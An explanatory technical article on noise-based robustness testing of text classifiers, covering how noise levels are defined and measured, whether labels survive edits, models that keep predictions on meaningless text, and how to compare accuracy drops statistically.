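Deleting each word of a 20-word sentence independently with probability 0.1 removes two words on average, but often removes more or fewer. The sentence stays unchanged with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It loses one word 27% of the time, two words 29%, three words 19%, and four or more 13%.

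| Operation at α = 0.1 | What the program does | Expected share of original words affected | Chance that the sentence is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces 2 words | 10% | 0% |
| Random insertion | Adds 2 words | 0% | 0% |
| Random swap | Makes 2 swaps | 19% | 0.5% |
| Random deletion | Deletes 2 words on average | 10% | 12% |

The swap row has a small chance of no change because the second swap reverses the first once in 190 times.

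A fixed count and a per-word probability can give different accuracies even when the operation and the average number of changed words are the same. Suppose a model classifies this sentence correctly unless three or more words are missing. Deleting exactly two words will never make it fail, but deleting each word independently at the same α will make it fail 32% of the time.

### When the eligible words run out

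Synonym replacement can only change words that have synonyms. Eight of the thirteen words in the film review are eligible, so it can change at most 62% of the review, whatever the value of α.

The share of words that can be replaced may be much lower than the noise level. Marjanović and colleagues set eight levels of noise (0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95), but report that they could replace only about 16.2% of the words in Hummingbird, from which they took annotated film-review sentences, and 18.4% in SemEval, a set of tweets. If so, the six levels from 0.25 upwards were all higher than the share of words that could be replaced with synonyms.

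The two percentages, 16.2% and 18.4%, may be the shares of words that the program could not replace, rather than the shares it could. Marjanović and colleagues describe the words as mainly rare words, slang, misspellings and unreadable hashtags, which sounds like a description of words without synonyms. Besides using dictionary synonyms, the program could replace "a" with "that", one person's name with another, "7" with "seven", and a full stop with a question mark, so it seems unlikely that it could replace only a sixth of the words. If the percentages are the shares it could not replace, the ceilings are about 84% and 82%, still below a level of 0.95.

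Below the ceiling, the realised rate r depends on when the program checks whether a word is eligible. Let s be the eligible share of the text.

Some programs draw positions first. They pick αl positions from the whole text and change only those that turn out to hold an eligible word. Each position does so with probability s, so the expected number of changes is αl × s. Dividing by l gives

r = αs

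Other programs check eligibility first. They list the sl eligible words and change αl of them, or all of them if there are fewer than αl. This gives

r = min(α, s)

Wei and Zou's synonym replacement code works in this second way, because it doesn't count a word without synonyms towards n. Ignoring rounding, the table compares the two rules for the film review's eligible share and the lower of the two reported figures.

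| α | s = 62%, draw first | s = 62%, check first | s = 16.2%, draw first | s = 16.2%, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 25% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 31% | 50% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 58% | 62% | 15% | 16% |

With an eligible share s of 16.2%, the two programs differ sixfold in how many words they replace at α = 0.10, though a researcher could truthfully describe either as synonym replacement at α = 0.1. Their robustness curves also differ in shape. The program that checks first replaces no more words once α passes s, so accuracy levels off. Someone who sees only α on the axis might conclude that the model copes well with heavy noise. Marjanović and colleagues found that synonyms were among the least damaging of their seven noise types, and a low ceiling on replacements would explain part of that.

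The eligible share s also varies from text to text, which lowers the average realised rate further. Suppose s is 10% in half the texts and 50% in the rest, for an average of 30%. At α = 0.3, a program that checks eligibility first changes 10% of the words in the first group of texts and 30% in the second. The average realised rate is 20%, although α and the average eligible share are both 30%.

Software can also cap the number of words changed. TextFlint's word-substitution class has a default rate of 0.1, with a minimum of one word and a maximum of ten. At that rate a 233-word review should get 23 substitutions, but the maximum cuts this to ten, or 4% of the words. Raising the rate to 0.2 or 0.4 has no effect unless the tester also raises the maximum. nlpaug, another library for altering text, has similar minimum and maximum settings, and Keras' *RandomSwap* accepts a limit on the number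 of swaps and a list of words to skip. Since these limits affect long texts most, a test set with both tweets and long reviews can have proportionally more noise in the tweets.

### Counting the edits afterwards

A tester can find the realised amount of editing by comparing each corrupted text with its original. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, do this with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They were testing automatic scores for machine-written text rather than classifiers, but the calculation is the same. They divide the distance by the length of the original and average over all the texts:

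noise ratio = (1/|H|) Σ Lev(h′, h) / len(h)

Here H is the set of original texts, |H| is how many there are, and h′ is the noisy version of h.

Measured in words, the ratio is 10% for two replacements, two insertions or two deletions in a twenty-word sentence. The ratio also reflects changes that α does not. If one replacement alters six occurrences of "film", the distance is 6. If a program replaces a single "film" with "motion picture", the distance is 2, one substitution and one insertion. If a second swap reverses the first, the distance returns to 0. The shortened film review at α = 0.2, which lost three of its thirteen words, has a ratio of 23%.

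The Levenshtein distance has no operation for exchanging words, so exchanging two words normally takes two substitutions. He and colleagues therefore halve the ratio for noise based on switching, so that one exchange counts as one edit. Halving works less well for larger moves. One of their tests exchanges the left and right halves of a sentence. If no word repeats, the ratio is 100%, or 50% after halving, although each half still reads normally.

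He and colleagues call the ratio a "crude proxy" for the amount of noise across different types. A seven-word sentence shows why:

- The original is "This is not the film to see."
- Changing "not" to "now" gives "This is now the film to see."
- Changing "the" to "a" gives "This is not a film to see."

Both changes replace one of seven words, a ratio of 14%. The first turns a warning into a recommendation, while the second barely affects the meaning. The ratio counts substitutions without weighting words by importance or comparing the result with the training data.

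Grammar can distort the ratio too. In He and colleagues' example of negation, "She went" becomes "She did not go", which takes three edits to reverse the meaning. Their test measures the amount of negation as a share of sentences, but the amount of article removal as a share of articles. Removing every article from the film review gives a ratio of 15%, because the review has only two. Negating half the sentences is therefore not the same amount of noise as removing half the articles, and the ratio at least puts both on one scale. He and colleagues mostly use that scale within one type of noise, to check whether a score falls steadily as the ratio rises. That use doesn't require equal ratios to be equally harmful across types.

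### Nested noise and repeated draws

A program that corrupts the same texts at several noise levels can either choose its edits at random again for each level or keep the edits from the level below and add more. The second method is called nested noise.

The versions of the film review in the first section's table are not nested, since "comedy" is missing at α = 0.2 but present at α = 0.4. A nested version at 0.4 would keep the three earlier deletions ("comedy", "played" and "back") and add two more, perhaps "sad" and "the", to give "A superior human out on roads of life."

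For deletion, nesting takes one small change to the usual procedure:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each word, and save it.
2. At level α, delete every word whose number is below α.
3. Use the same saved numbers at every other level.

A word with the number 0.15 stays in the text at α = 0.1 and is deleted at 0.2 and above. At any one level, each possible result is as likely as it would be under ordinary independent deletion. For replacement, the program can save a random ranking of the words and replace the first αl of them. It should also save the substitutes, or "sad" might become "pitiful" at one level and "lamentable" at the next. Swaps can't be fully nested this way, because even if the program keeps the earlier swaps and adds new ones, a later swap may put a word back where it started.

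Marjanović and colleagues nest their random noise, so words altered at one level stay altered at higher levels. They also use two other rankings, one that starts with the words human annotators marked as important and one based on the model's sensitivity to each word. The edits are nested under all three, but the ranking can't be inferred from α, because α = 0.25 can mean altering a quarter of the words at random or the most important quarter by the annotators' ranking.

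Nesting makes it easier to compare levels. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies at two levels, then

Var(A₂ − A₁) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂)

For a fixed test set, drawing new edits at each level makes the covariance between levels zero. Sharing edits across levels usually makes it positive, because a text that loses a vital word at the lower level also lacks it at the higher one. The positive covariance reduces the variance of the difference, but one unlucky ranking then affects the whole curve. If "superior" comes first in the film review's ranking, it is missing at every level that makes any edit. A nested curve can therefore be smooth but wrong throughout, so the tester still needs to repeat the process with several rankings.

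Five repetitions are common, and He et al., Náplava et al., and Khomiakov and Frellsen all use that number. He et al. also use the same random seeds for every score they test, so that differences between scores don't come from easier noise. The same precaution makes sense when comparing classifiers. In Khomiakov and Frellsen's study, the repetitions also cover variation in the language model's answers, which can differ for the same input.

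How much the draws matter depends on the size of the test set. Let qᵢ be the probability, over random edits, that the model classifies text i correctly. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the program edits each of N texts independently, the standard deviation of accuracy from one draw to the next is

√(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / N

The standard deviation of accuracy across random noise draws can't exceed 1/(2√N), where N is the number of texts. It reaches that limit when every text has an even chance of being classified correctly. Marjanović and colleagues test 62 annotated film-review sentences, for which the limit is 6.4 percentage points, and 1,659 tweets, for which it is 1.2 points. Averaging five independent draws divides the standard deviation by √5, which lowers the film-review limit to 2.8 points.

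More noise draws don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 62 randomly chosen clean texts has a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points.

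## Whether the correct label survives the noise

A noise test scores the model against the original labels, so the result means little unless those labels are still correct for the corrupted texts. This condition is called label preservation. Let g(x) be the class a careful reader would give to a text x. An edit that turns x into x′ preserves the label y if g(x′) = y. Otherwise, the edited text either belongs to another class or fits no class, in which case g(x′) is undefined.

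The same edit can preserve the correct label for one task and change it for another. Deleting "not" from "this film is not funny" changes the correct sentiment from negative to positive, but the correct topic is still "film". Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) give a similar example with verb tense in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*. Changing "is" to "was" may change the right answer to a question, but not the disease names a program should find in the same text. So a tester can't assume that deletion or synonym replacement preserves labels in general, and has to check each combination of operation, noise level and task.

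The definition above bases the correct label on the text as it stands, but some testers care more about the person who wrote it. Suppose speech-to-text software drops "not" from a customer's complaint. The customer is still unhappy, so the company still wants the label "negative", but no classifier could recover it from the text alone. The resulting mistake harms the company, though it is hardly a flaw in the classifier.

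### How outdated labels distort the score

Take a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative and scores 90% on clean text. At some noise level, the edits have reversed the correct label of 8% of the reviews. Suppose the model reads the corrupted reviews as well as it read the clean ones, so that it gives the correct label, old or new, 90% of the time. The tester, who still has the old labels, marks it right on 90% of the intact reviews and on only 10% of the reversed ones:

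0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.836

Measured accuracy has fallen by 6.4 points, although the model classifies the text no worse than before. A second model that misses every kind of reversal and still gives the original label as often as it did on clean text would keep its measured accuracy of 90%.

| | Correct on the 92% with intact labels | Correct on the 8% with reversed labels | Score against old labels | Score against correct labels |
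|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the reversals | 90% | 90% | 83.6% | 90% |
| Model that misses them | 90% | 10% | 90% | 83.6% |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order. More generally, let c be the share of texts whose correct label has changed, b the model's accuracy on those texts by the correct labels, and k the share of them on which it gives the old label. If every text still has some correct label, then

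correct accuracy − measured accuracy = c(b − k)

Since b − k lies between −1 and 1, a tester who knows only that c is 8% can be wrong by up to 8 points in either direction. A measured fall of 10 points could be a true fall of 2 to 18 points. To narrow that range, someone has to relabel a sample of the corrupted texts.

### What human readers made of the edited texts

Moradi and Samwald recruited 20 participants and showed them edited texts next to the originals. Each participant judged 30 texts with edits that the researchers expected to be harmless (typing errors, repeated words and wrong verb forms). On average, the participants found 94% of these texts understandable and unchanged in meaning.

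Each participant also judged 20 texts with riskier edits: deletion, synonym replacement, negation or a change of word order. They said whether each text still made sense for the task and whether it still fitted its label. 39% of the texts made sense and fitted their label, 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense.

Those figures should worry anyone who runs such a test without checking the texts. However, they pool four operations, and one of these, negation, is supposed to change the meaning and probably produced many of the changed labels. The study gives no separate figures for deletion or synonyms. The participants could also see the original text, which must have made the damaged version easier to understand.

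A second set of figures in the same paper does separate the operations. The researchers report how many edited texts annotators had to check to get 200 usable ones for each dataset. The table converts these counts into the share of texts the annotators rejected, for short film reviews (the SST dataset) and questions (TREC).

| Maximum edits per text | Deletion, reviews | Deletion, questions | Synonyms, reviews | Synonyms, questions |
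|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 34% | 26% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 42% | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| 4 | 56% | 54% | 31% | 35% |

Deletion starts at about the same level as synonym replacement but gets worse much faster. This is not surprising for texts this short, since four deletions remove half of "How much was a ticket for the Titanic?" The table shows only the share of texts the annotators threw out. They kept a text if they could correct its label, so the share whose original label was wrong is at least as high, and probably higher.

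Checking the texts introduces selection bias. By four deletions, the annotators were discarding more than half of the reviews, and those they kept are presumably the ones in which the deletions happened to hit unimportant words. Testing on the 200 reviews kept is still fairer than testing with wrong labels, but it is milder than the number of edits suggests, and the gap grows as the edits increase.

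Moradi and Samwald did not check the reordered texts before testing models on them, because they expected reordering to preserve the meaning. But in the user study, they included word order changes among the risky edits. Part of BERT's large drop in performance on reordered questions may therefore come from questions that no longer had a clear answer. For the clinical study, the researchers added word order changes to the edits they checked by hand.

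The clinical study also had ten readers of its own, all of whom had a medical degree or were studying for one. Each received a questionnaire with 50 edited texts, 20 of which had the riskier edits. By majority vote, 30% of those 20 texts kept their meaning, 25% were understandable but meant something else, and 40% were no longer understandable. The vote was tied on the remaining 5%. Of the texts with milder edits, 87% kept their meaning.

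These results point the same way as the general study, but they are less precise than they look. Thirty per cent of 20 texts is six texts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 54%. Agreement among the participants was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Moradi and colleagues also asked the participants about meaning, not about labels. One of their deletions turns "acutely short of breath" into "short of breath", which would matter to a doctor but would not change the label for many tasks.

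### How many synonyms are really synonyms

Synonym replacement is supposed to be the safe operation, but it can go wrong, mostly with words that have several senses. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) counted how often the chosen synonym belongs to the wrong sense. They took 4,140 news items that an attack called PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. PWWS draws its substitutes from WordNet and, like Wei and Zou's code, pools the synonyms of all of a word's senses. Chiang and Lee used software to estimate the original sense of each of the 26,600 replaced words.

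Only about 20% of the substitutes were synonyms in that sense. Another 75% were synonyms in some other sense, and about 4% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. In their example, a program that pools synonyms from all of a word's senses can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it".

A text can keep its correct label despite wrong-sense synonyms, so this does not mean that 75% of the labels are wrong. "I highly urge it" is bad English, but most readers would still take it as praise. The classifier in the study sorted news by topic, and a sports report may well remain recognisable with about five wrong-sense synonyms, the average here. Random replacement could also produce fewer invalid substitutes than an attack, which looks for substitutions that change the prediction. The software that estimated the senses must have made some errors too. Even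 so, nothing makes a random draw from pooled synonyms favour the right sense, so there is little reason to expect most of its substitutes to be valid.

The other sources of substitutes did no better by this standard. Chiang and Lee collected the top 30 candidates for each word from GloVe vectors that earlier researchers had adjusted to separate antonyms, and from BERT's predictions for the hidden word. On average, the 30 candidates from the vectors included 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and BERT's included 0.08. About 27 of the vectors' candidates and about 29 of BERT's had no relation to the original word listed in WordNet. The standard is harsh because WordNet doesn't list every word that would work in a given sentence, but Chiang and Lee describe most of the unlisted candidates as unrelated.

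Filters that compare the text before and after the edit are meant to catch bad substitutes. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text and measured similarity with a sentence encoder, texts with antonyms scored almost the same as texts with synonyms. A check like the one TextAttack uses for CLARE could therefore easily accept "clumsy" in place of "superior". The adjusted word vectors scored 0.98 out of 1 at telling antonyms from valid synonyms, but only 0.63 on synonyms from the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for random guessing. So with the right word vectors, a tester can filter out most antonyms automatically, but will still need people to find the other bad substitutes.

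### Wei and Zou's evidence

Many noise tests borrow their operations from EDA, so it matters how Wei and Zou checked that the labels survive. They trained a recurrent network, without augmentation, to tell the pros from the cons in product reviews. They then made nine edited versions of each test sentence, ran the original and edited sentences through the network, and took the outputs of its last dense layer. They used t-SNE to reduce these outputs to points on a two-dimensional plot. The points for the edited sentences were close to those for their originals, so Wei and Zou concluded that most of the edited sentences had kept their labels.

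The plot shows how the network processed the sentences, not what they mean. A network that ignores "not" will place "this film is funny" right next to "this film is not funny", and the plot will wrongly suggest that the label survived. The plot supports the argument only if the network is sensitive to every edit that changes the label, and a noise test is meant to measure that sensitivity. The check also covers only one network and one dataset, t-SNE can distort distances, and no person read the edited sentences.

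Wei and Zou's training experiments provide some evidence against high noise levels. Augmentation with synonym replacement helped at low α and hurt at high α, and they suggest that too many replacements change the identity of a sentence. The gains from random swap declined from α = 0.3 upward. Deletion did severe harm at high levels, where they considered the sentences likely to be unintelligible. This evidence is indirect, because a model could also train badly on such sentences for other reasons. But it suggests that researchers who test a classifier with EDA's operations at α up to 0.5 can't cite EDA to show that the labels are still correct.

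### Models that keep their answer without support

Besides marking a model wrong when it has read the edited text correctly, a noise test can count an answer as a success when the edits have removed the basis for any answer and the model still gives the original one.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to the model's prediction, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which the model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They deleted words only from the hypothesis, and on average 1.5 words were enough to keep the prediction. One hypothesis about people dancing in the street was reduced to the single word "dancing", and the model still predicted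 "contradiction".

People, unlike the model, became less accurate when the examples were shortened. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly and gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another. When the correct answer was entailment, human accuracy fell from 76% to 28%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. For contradiction, it fell from 76% to 61%. On a reading-comprehension task with shortened questions, the human score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, while the questions were shortened in a way that kept the model's answers the same.

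One of those questions was originally "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage mentioned two teams, so without the word "Broncos" nobody could have known which one the question was about. The model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues searched specifically for deletions that leave the prediction unchanged, so their result shows that such deletions exist but not how often random deletion would produce them.

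In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) measured how often the model RoBERTa kept its prediction after edits meant to destroy a text's meaning completely. One edit shuffled the words until no two neighbours from the original were still together. Another deleted the half of the words that mattered least to the model. Crowd workers judged 100 texts from each edit, with three workers per text. They called 94% of the shuffled texts and 86% of the half-deleted ones incomprehensible, compared with 8% of unedited texts.

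| Task | Same prediction after shuffling | Same prediction after dropping half the words | Agreement expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 79% | 69% | 33% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 81% | 73% | 33% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88% | 80% | 50% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 80% | 77% | 50% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 85% | 83% | 50% |

The model's confidence on the sentiment task also stayed high, averaging 99.1% across all the destructive edits, compared with 99.8% on ordinary text.

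Gupta and colleagues argue that these texts have no correct label, so a reliable model should agree with its earlier answer only by chance. This seems right for inference, because a jumble of words can't follow from anything, but the argument is much less convincing for sentiment. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled a sentence that praised a film's performances into "'s thrilling film are performances the". A crowd worker would be right to call that incomprehensible as a sentence, but most people would readily call it positive. Gupta and colleagues' workers judged whether the texts made sense and weren't asked to guess the label. The paper also found that models trained on shuffled sentences do nearly as well on normal sentences as models trained in the usual way, so in these datasets the words alone contain most of the information needed for the label.

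Pham and colleagues tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, using only examples that each classifier had answered correctly, with equal numbers from both classes. Clean accuracy was therefore 100%, and guessing would give 50%. After they shuffled the words of one sentence in each example, between 76% and 89% of the answers stayed the same on five of six tasks. They also tried exchanging two nouns, which is close to one step of random swap and turned one question into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The sentiment classifiers gave the same answer 98% of the time, which is probably right, since exchanging "film" and "plot" rarely turns praise into criticism. The classifiers for duplicate questions gave the same answer 87% of the time, which is harder to defend if the exchange changes the question's meaning.

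On the sixth task, deciding whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, accuracy fell to 50.7%. The classifiers correctly called most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable. Half of the test sentences had the label "acceptable", and shuffling made nearly all of those labels wrong, so a perfect judge of grammar would also have scored about 50%. On this evidence, these classifiers were the only ones in the study that responded properly to the damage, although the robustness curve alone would make them look the most fragile.

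In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each inference example, leaving no word in its original position. For 98.7% of the examples, RoBERTa gave the correct original label for at least one version, compared with an accuracy of 90.6% on the unshuffled text. The 98.7% figure is the most quoted in this line of work, but with three classes and 100 attempts, random guessing would also hit the right label at least once for practically every example. The paper shows separately that the model's outputs are far from random guesses. That evidence, together with the agreement rates above, makes a better case for insensitivity to word order than the 98.7% figure does.

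### Why a flat curve is not always the ideal

Given these results, a tester should hope for a robustness curve that stays level as α rises only when the noise is the kind readers easily correct for, such as typing errors and repeated words. When edits change or erase the correct label, even a perfect reader's score against the original labels would fall.

It is possible to estimate by how much. At a given noise level, let v be the share of texts whose original label is still correct and u the share that have no correct label. A reader who makes no mistakes, and who guesses evenly among K classes when the text supports none of them, would score

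v + u/K

With the proportions from the first user study (v = 0.39, u = 0.49) and two classes, this comes to 63.5%. A model that scored 90% on those texts would be using something other than their meaning. The proportions come from a mixture of tasks and operations, so 63.5% isn't a target for any real test, but the calculation shows that a score can be too high as well as too low. If the remaining words are still evidence for the original label, as "thrilling" is, a sensible guesser would do better than u/K and the ideal curve would fall less.

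Sinha and colleagues considered what a model that is sensitive to word order might do with a shuffled inference example. It could treat the example as meaningless and always answer "neutral", or it could fail to interpret it and choose among the three labels at random. Either policy would score about a third against the original labels if the classes are balanced. Only a model that ignores word order would keep its original score, and the models they tested behaved most like this.

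Gupta and colleagues found that models can also learn to recognise meaningless input without losing accuracy on normal text. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) gives the classifier an extra class for invalid text, which makes models highly sensitive to shuffling, even on an inference dataset that they did not train on. An ordinary noise test would count every answer of "invalid" as an error, so the measured accuracy of these models would fall faster with noise than that of models without the extra class.

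Another option is to stop assuming that the label stays the same. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) proposes edits that change the text and the label together in a known way. Tests built from these edits exposed the most model defects on five of six benchmarks, compared with tests that assume an unchanged label. However, this approach requires knowing how each edit affects the label, which is unknown for random deletion.

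### A protocol that expects accuracy to fall

In March 2026, Khomiakov and Frellsen turned the usual reading of a noise test upside down. Their subject is the language-model judge, meaning a language model that labels or grades texts in place of a human annotator. If the input gets steadily noisier and the judge's accuracy doesn't fall, they argue, then the judge is either exploiting some accidental regularity in the data or paying too little attention to the content. They use this to decide whether to trust a judge with a given task:

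1. Give the judge a description of the task and 20 labelled examples, and measure its score on clean inputs.
2. Corrupt the inputs at several levels from weak to strong, with five repetitions at each level.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores, P = β₀ + β₁n, where n is the amount of noise.
4. Test whether the slope β₁ is below zero, at the 5% significance level.
5. Accept the judge for this task only if it is.

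The judge in the main experiments was GPT-5-mini, which is several generations newer than the networks in the shuffling studies. The text noise combined word dropping with typing errors and random insertions and deletions. Accuracy fell significantly on all four sentiment datasets. As the severity setting goes from 0 to 1, fitted accuracy drops by about 21 percentage points on IMDB's long film reviews and by 37 to 42 points on the other three. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that IMDB fell less than Yelp because it has two classes and Yelp has five, so accuracy on Yelp can fall further before it reaches chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the steepest fall was on SST-2, which also has two classes. Length may matter too, because reviewers repeat their verdict in a long review but usually not in a single sentence.

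GPT-5-mini's answers did change, at least under this kind of noise. The experiment didn't include shuffled words, so it doesn't show whether newer models are still as insensitive to word order as RoBERTa was.

The protocol revealed far more problems in numerical tables, where the noise consisted of random amounts added to the numbers. Accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification datasets, and the equivalent score fell on 5 of 21 regression datasets. Some of the 49 may have qualified by chance, since a significant fall under either of two kinds of noise was enough. If noise had no effect on any dataset, roughly 7 to 14 of the 138 would still have qualified.

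There can also be innocent reasons why accuracy doesn't fall. The noise affected only the numerical columns, so a judge that rightly relied on the other columns would not respond to it, and a judge that was already guessing would do no worse. To test whether insensitivity to noise is a bad sign, Khomiakov and Frellsen compared accuracy without noise on 124 of the datasets. The median was 69.1% where the judge had responded to noise and 61.8% where it had not. The 95% interval for the 7.3-point difference runs from −3.6 to 18.6, so the data are compatible with no difference.

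Passing the test is also weak evidence of quality, because the slope only has to be negative. A judge whose accuracy drops sharply after one misspelling passes, and so does one whose accuracy declines because the corrupted texts no longer support their labels. Khomiakov and Frellsen did not have people relabel the corrupted texts, so their slopes can't distinguish the two cases.

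## What happens to accuracy as noise rises

Accuracy usually falls as the noise level α rises, but two testers can describe the same fall with quite different numbers. The simplest score is the absolute drop from clean accuracy, A(0) − A(α), in percentage points. The relative drop divides it by the clean accuracy:

R(α) = (A(0) − A(α)) / A(0)

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% has an absolute drop of 8 percentage points and a relative drop of 10%. Both drops are negative if noise raises accuracy.

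Yadav and colleagues also compress the whole curve into one number. They multiply each relative drop by Δα, the gap between neighbouring noise levels, and add up the results:

area ≈ Σ R(α) Δα

A smaller area means smaller losses overall. The table applies this to two invented topic classifiers, P and Q.

| Noise level α | Accuracy of P | Relative drop of P | Accuracy of Q | Relative drop of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
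| 0 | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 5% | 72% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 10% | 68% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 30% | 64% | 20% |

The area is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30) = 0.045 for P and 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) = 0.045 for Q, so the models are equally robust by this score. But P is 4 points better at the two lower noise levels and Q is 8 points better at 0.3, so the right choice depends on how much damage the tester expects.

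The tie also depends on the area formula and the range of noise levels. If the tester joins the points with straight lines and measures the area underneath, P gets 0.030 and Q gets 0.035, so P wins. If the test stops at α = 0.2, P wins by more. A tester who reports an area should state the range and the formula, and preferably print the curve as well.

### When absolute and relative drops disagree

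Yadav and colleagues tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps. They paired LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, both ordinary language models that write from left to right.

ARC-Challenge is the only one of the three tasks that resembles classification, because the model answers a science question by choosing A, B, C or D. The table shows accuracy averaged over 32 noise conditions, 20 that alter characters and 12 that alter words. The last column is an addition, explained below.

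| Model | Clean | Average under noise | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.0% | 64.3% | 21.7 points | 25.2% | 36% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 84.0% | 54.2% | 29.8 points | 35.4% | 51% |
| Dream-7B | 81.5% | 64.9% | 16.6 points | 20.4% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.0% | 72.0% | 18.0 points | 20.0% | 28% |

Dream has a smaller absolute drop than Qwen but a slightly larger relative one. The difference is trivial here but large on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Dream falls from 19.0% to 12.1% on it, losing 7 points, or 37% of its accuracy. Qwen falls from 82.5% to 56.8%, losing 26 points, or 31%. Qwen still solves about three times as many noisy problems as Dream solves clean ones, which neither measure of the drop reflects.

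Classification adds a complication because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If accuracy falls from 90% to the level of guessing, the relative drop is only 44% with two balanced classes but 89% with ten. A tester can correct for this by dividing the absolute drop by the model's original lead over guessing, A(0) − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The last column of the table shows the result. LLaMA-3's relative drop was 35%, but it lost about half its lead over guessing.

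### Comparing two models on the same texts

A fair comparison uses the same corrupted texts for both models and matches their answers text by text. Suppose P and Q classify 1,000 texts at α = 0.1. Both are right on 690, only P is right on 70, only Q is right on 30, and both are wrong on 210. P scores 76% and Q 72%, as in the first table.

The gap between them comes entirely from the 100 texts that only one model classifies correctly. If b is the number that only P gets right, c the number that only Q gets right, and N the total, the gap is (b − c)/N and its standard error is approximately

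√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

The standard error of the gap between the two models is 1.0 percentage point when both are tested on the same texts. It would have been about 2.0 points if the tester had given each model its own random set of 1,000 texts. The 4-point gap is therefore four standard errors in the paired test, but would be only about two in an unpaired one.

Everything above applies to a single draw of the noise. With five draws, the tester should average the results for each text before applying any statistical test, because treating five noisy copies of one review as independent reviews makes the result look more certain than it is.

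Yadav and colleagues paired the models' results by noise condition instead of by text. For each of the 32 conditions, they subtracted the diffusion model's relative drop in accuracy from that of the ordinary model it was compared with. On ARC, LLaDA's relative drop averaged 0.102 less than LLaMA-3's (p < 0.001), while Dream's averaged 0.004 more than Qwen's (p = 0.67).

These p-values are probably too small. Several conditions use the same type of noise at neighbouring rates, so they are hardly independent. Each model's 32 relative drops also share one clean accuracy, measured on only 200 questions. Dream's clean accuracy of 19.0% on GSM8K has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a chance error in that score would push all 32 drops in the same direction.

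### Results from the BERT era

Yadav and colleagues' averages combine many kinds of noise. Moradi and Samwald reported each operation separately in 2021. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the results show how much a ranking can depend on the operation. The table gives micro-F1 scores on TREC, where the task is to sort questions into 50 types. Each question had at most one edit.

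| Model | Clean | Deletion | Synonym replacement | Reordering | Repeated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 74.5 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 88.7 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 76.2 | 72.7 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 82.8 |

ELMo, which builds its word representations from characters, was the weakest model on clean text and under reordering, but the best under synonym replacement. BERT lost almost 25 points under synonym replacement and about 1 point when words were repeated. A model's score under one operation doesn't predict its score under another, and an average over operations would mostly reflect which operations the tester included.

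The deletion and synonym scores come from the 200 questions that the annotators approved, and a score near 70% on 200 texts has a standard error of about 3 points. ELMo's lead of 1.9 points over RoBERTa under synonym replacement could easily be chance, but its lead of 9.4 points over BERT is less likely to be. The clean scores come from all 500 test questions, so part of each drop in accuracy could be due to the change of questions rather than the edits.

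Some of the drop in accuracy comes from WordNet's odd synonyms. In one of Moradi and Samwald's examples, a question about the diameter of a golf ball became "What is the diam of a golf game ball?" RoBERTa had correctly labeled the original as a question about distance, but it labeled the altered version as a request for a definition. Most people would probably guess what the question meant, though "diam" might make them hesitate.

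Further edits did less harm than the first. Averaged over seven word-level operations, BERT's score on these questions fell by 8.8 points with at most one edit, 10.2 with two, 13.1 with three and 13.8 with four. One likely reason is that the first edit had already caused errors on the questions most sensitive to editing. Another is that the annotators had discarded more of the heavily edited texts.

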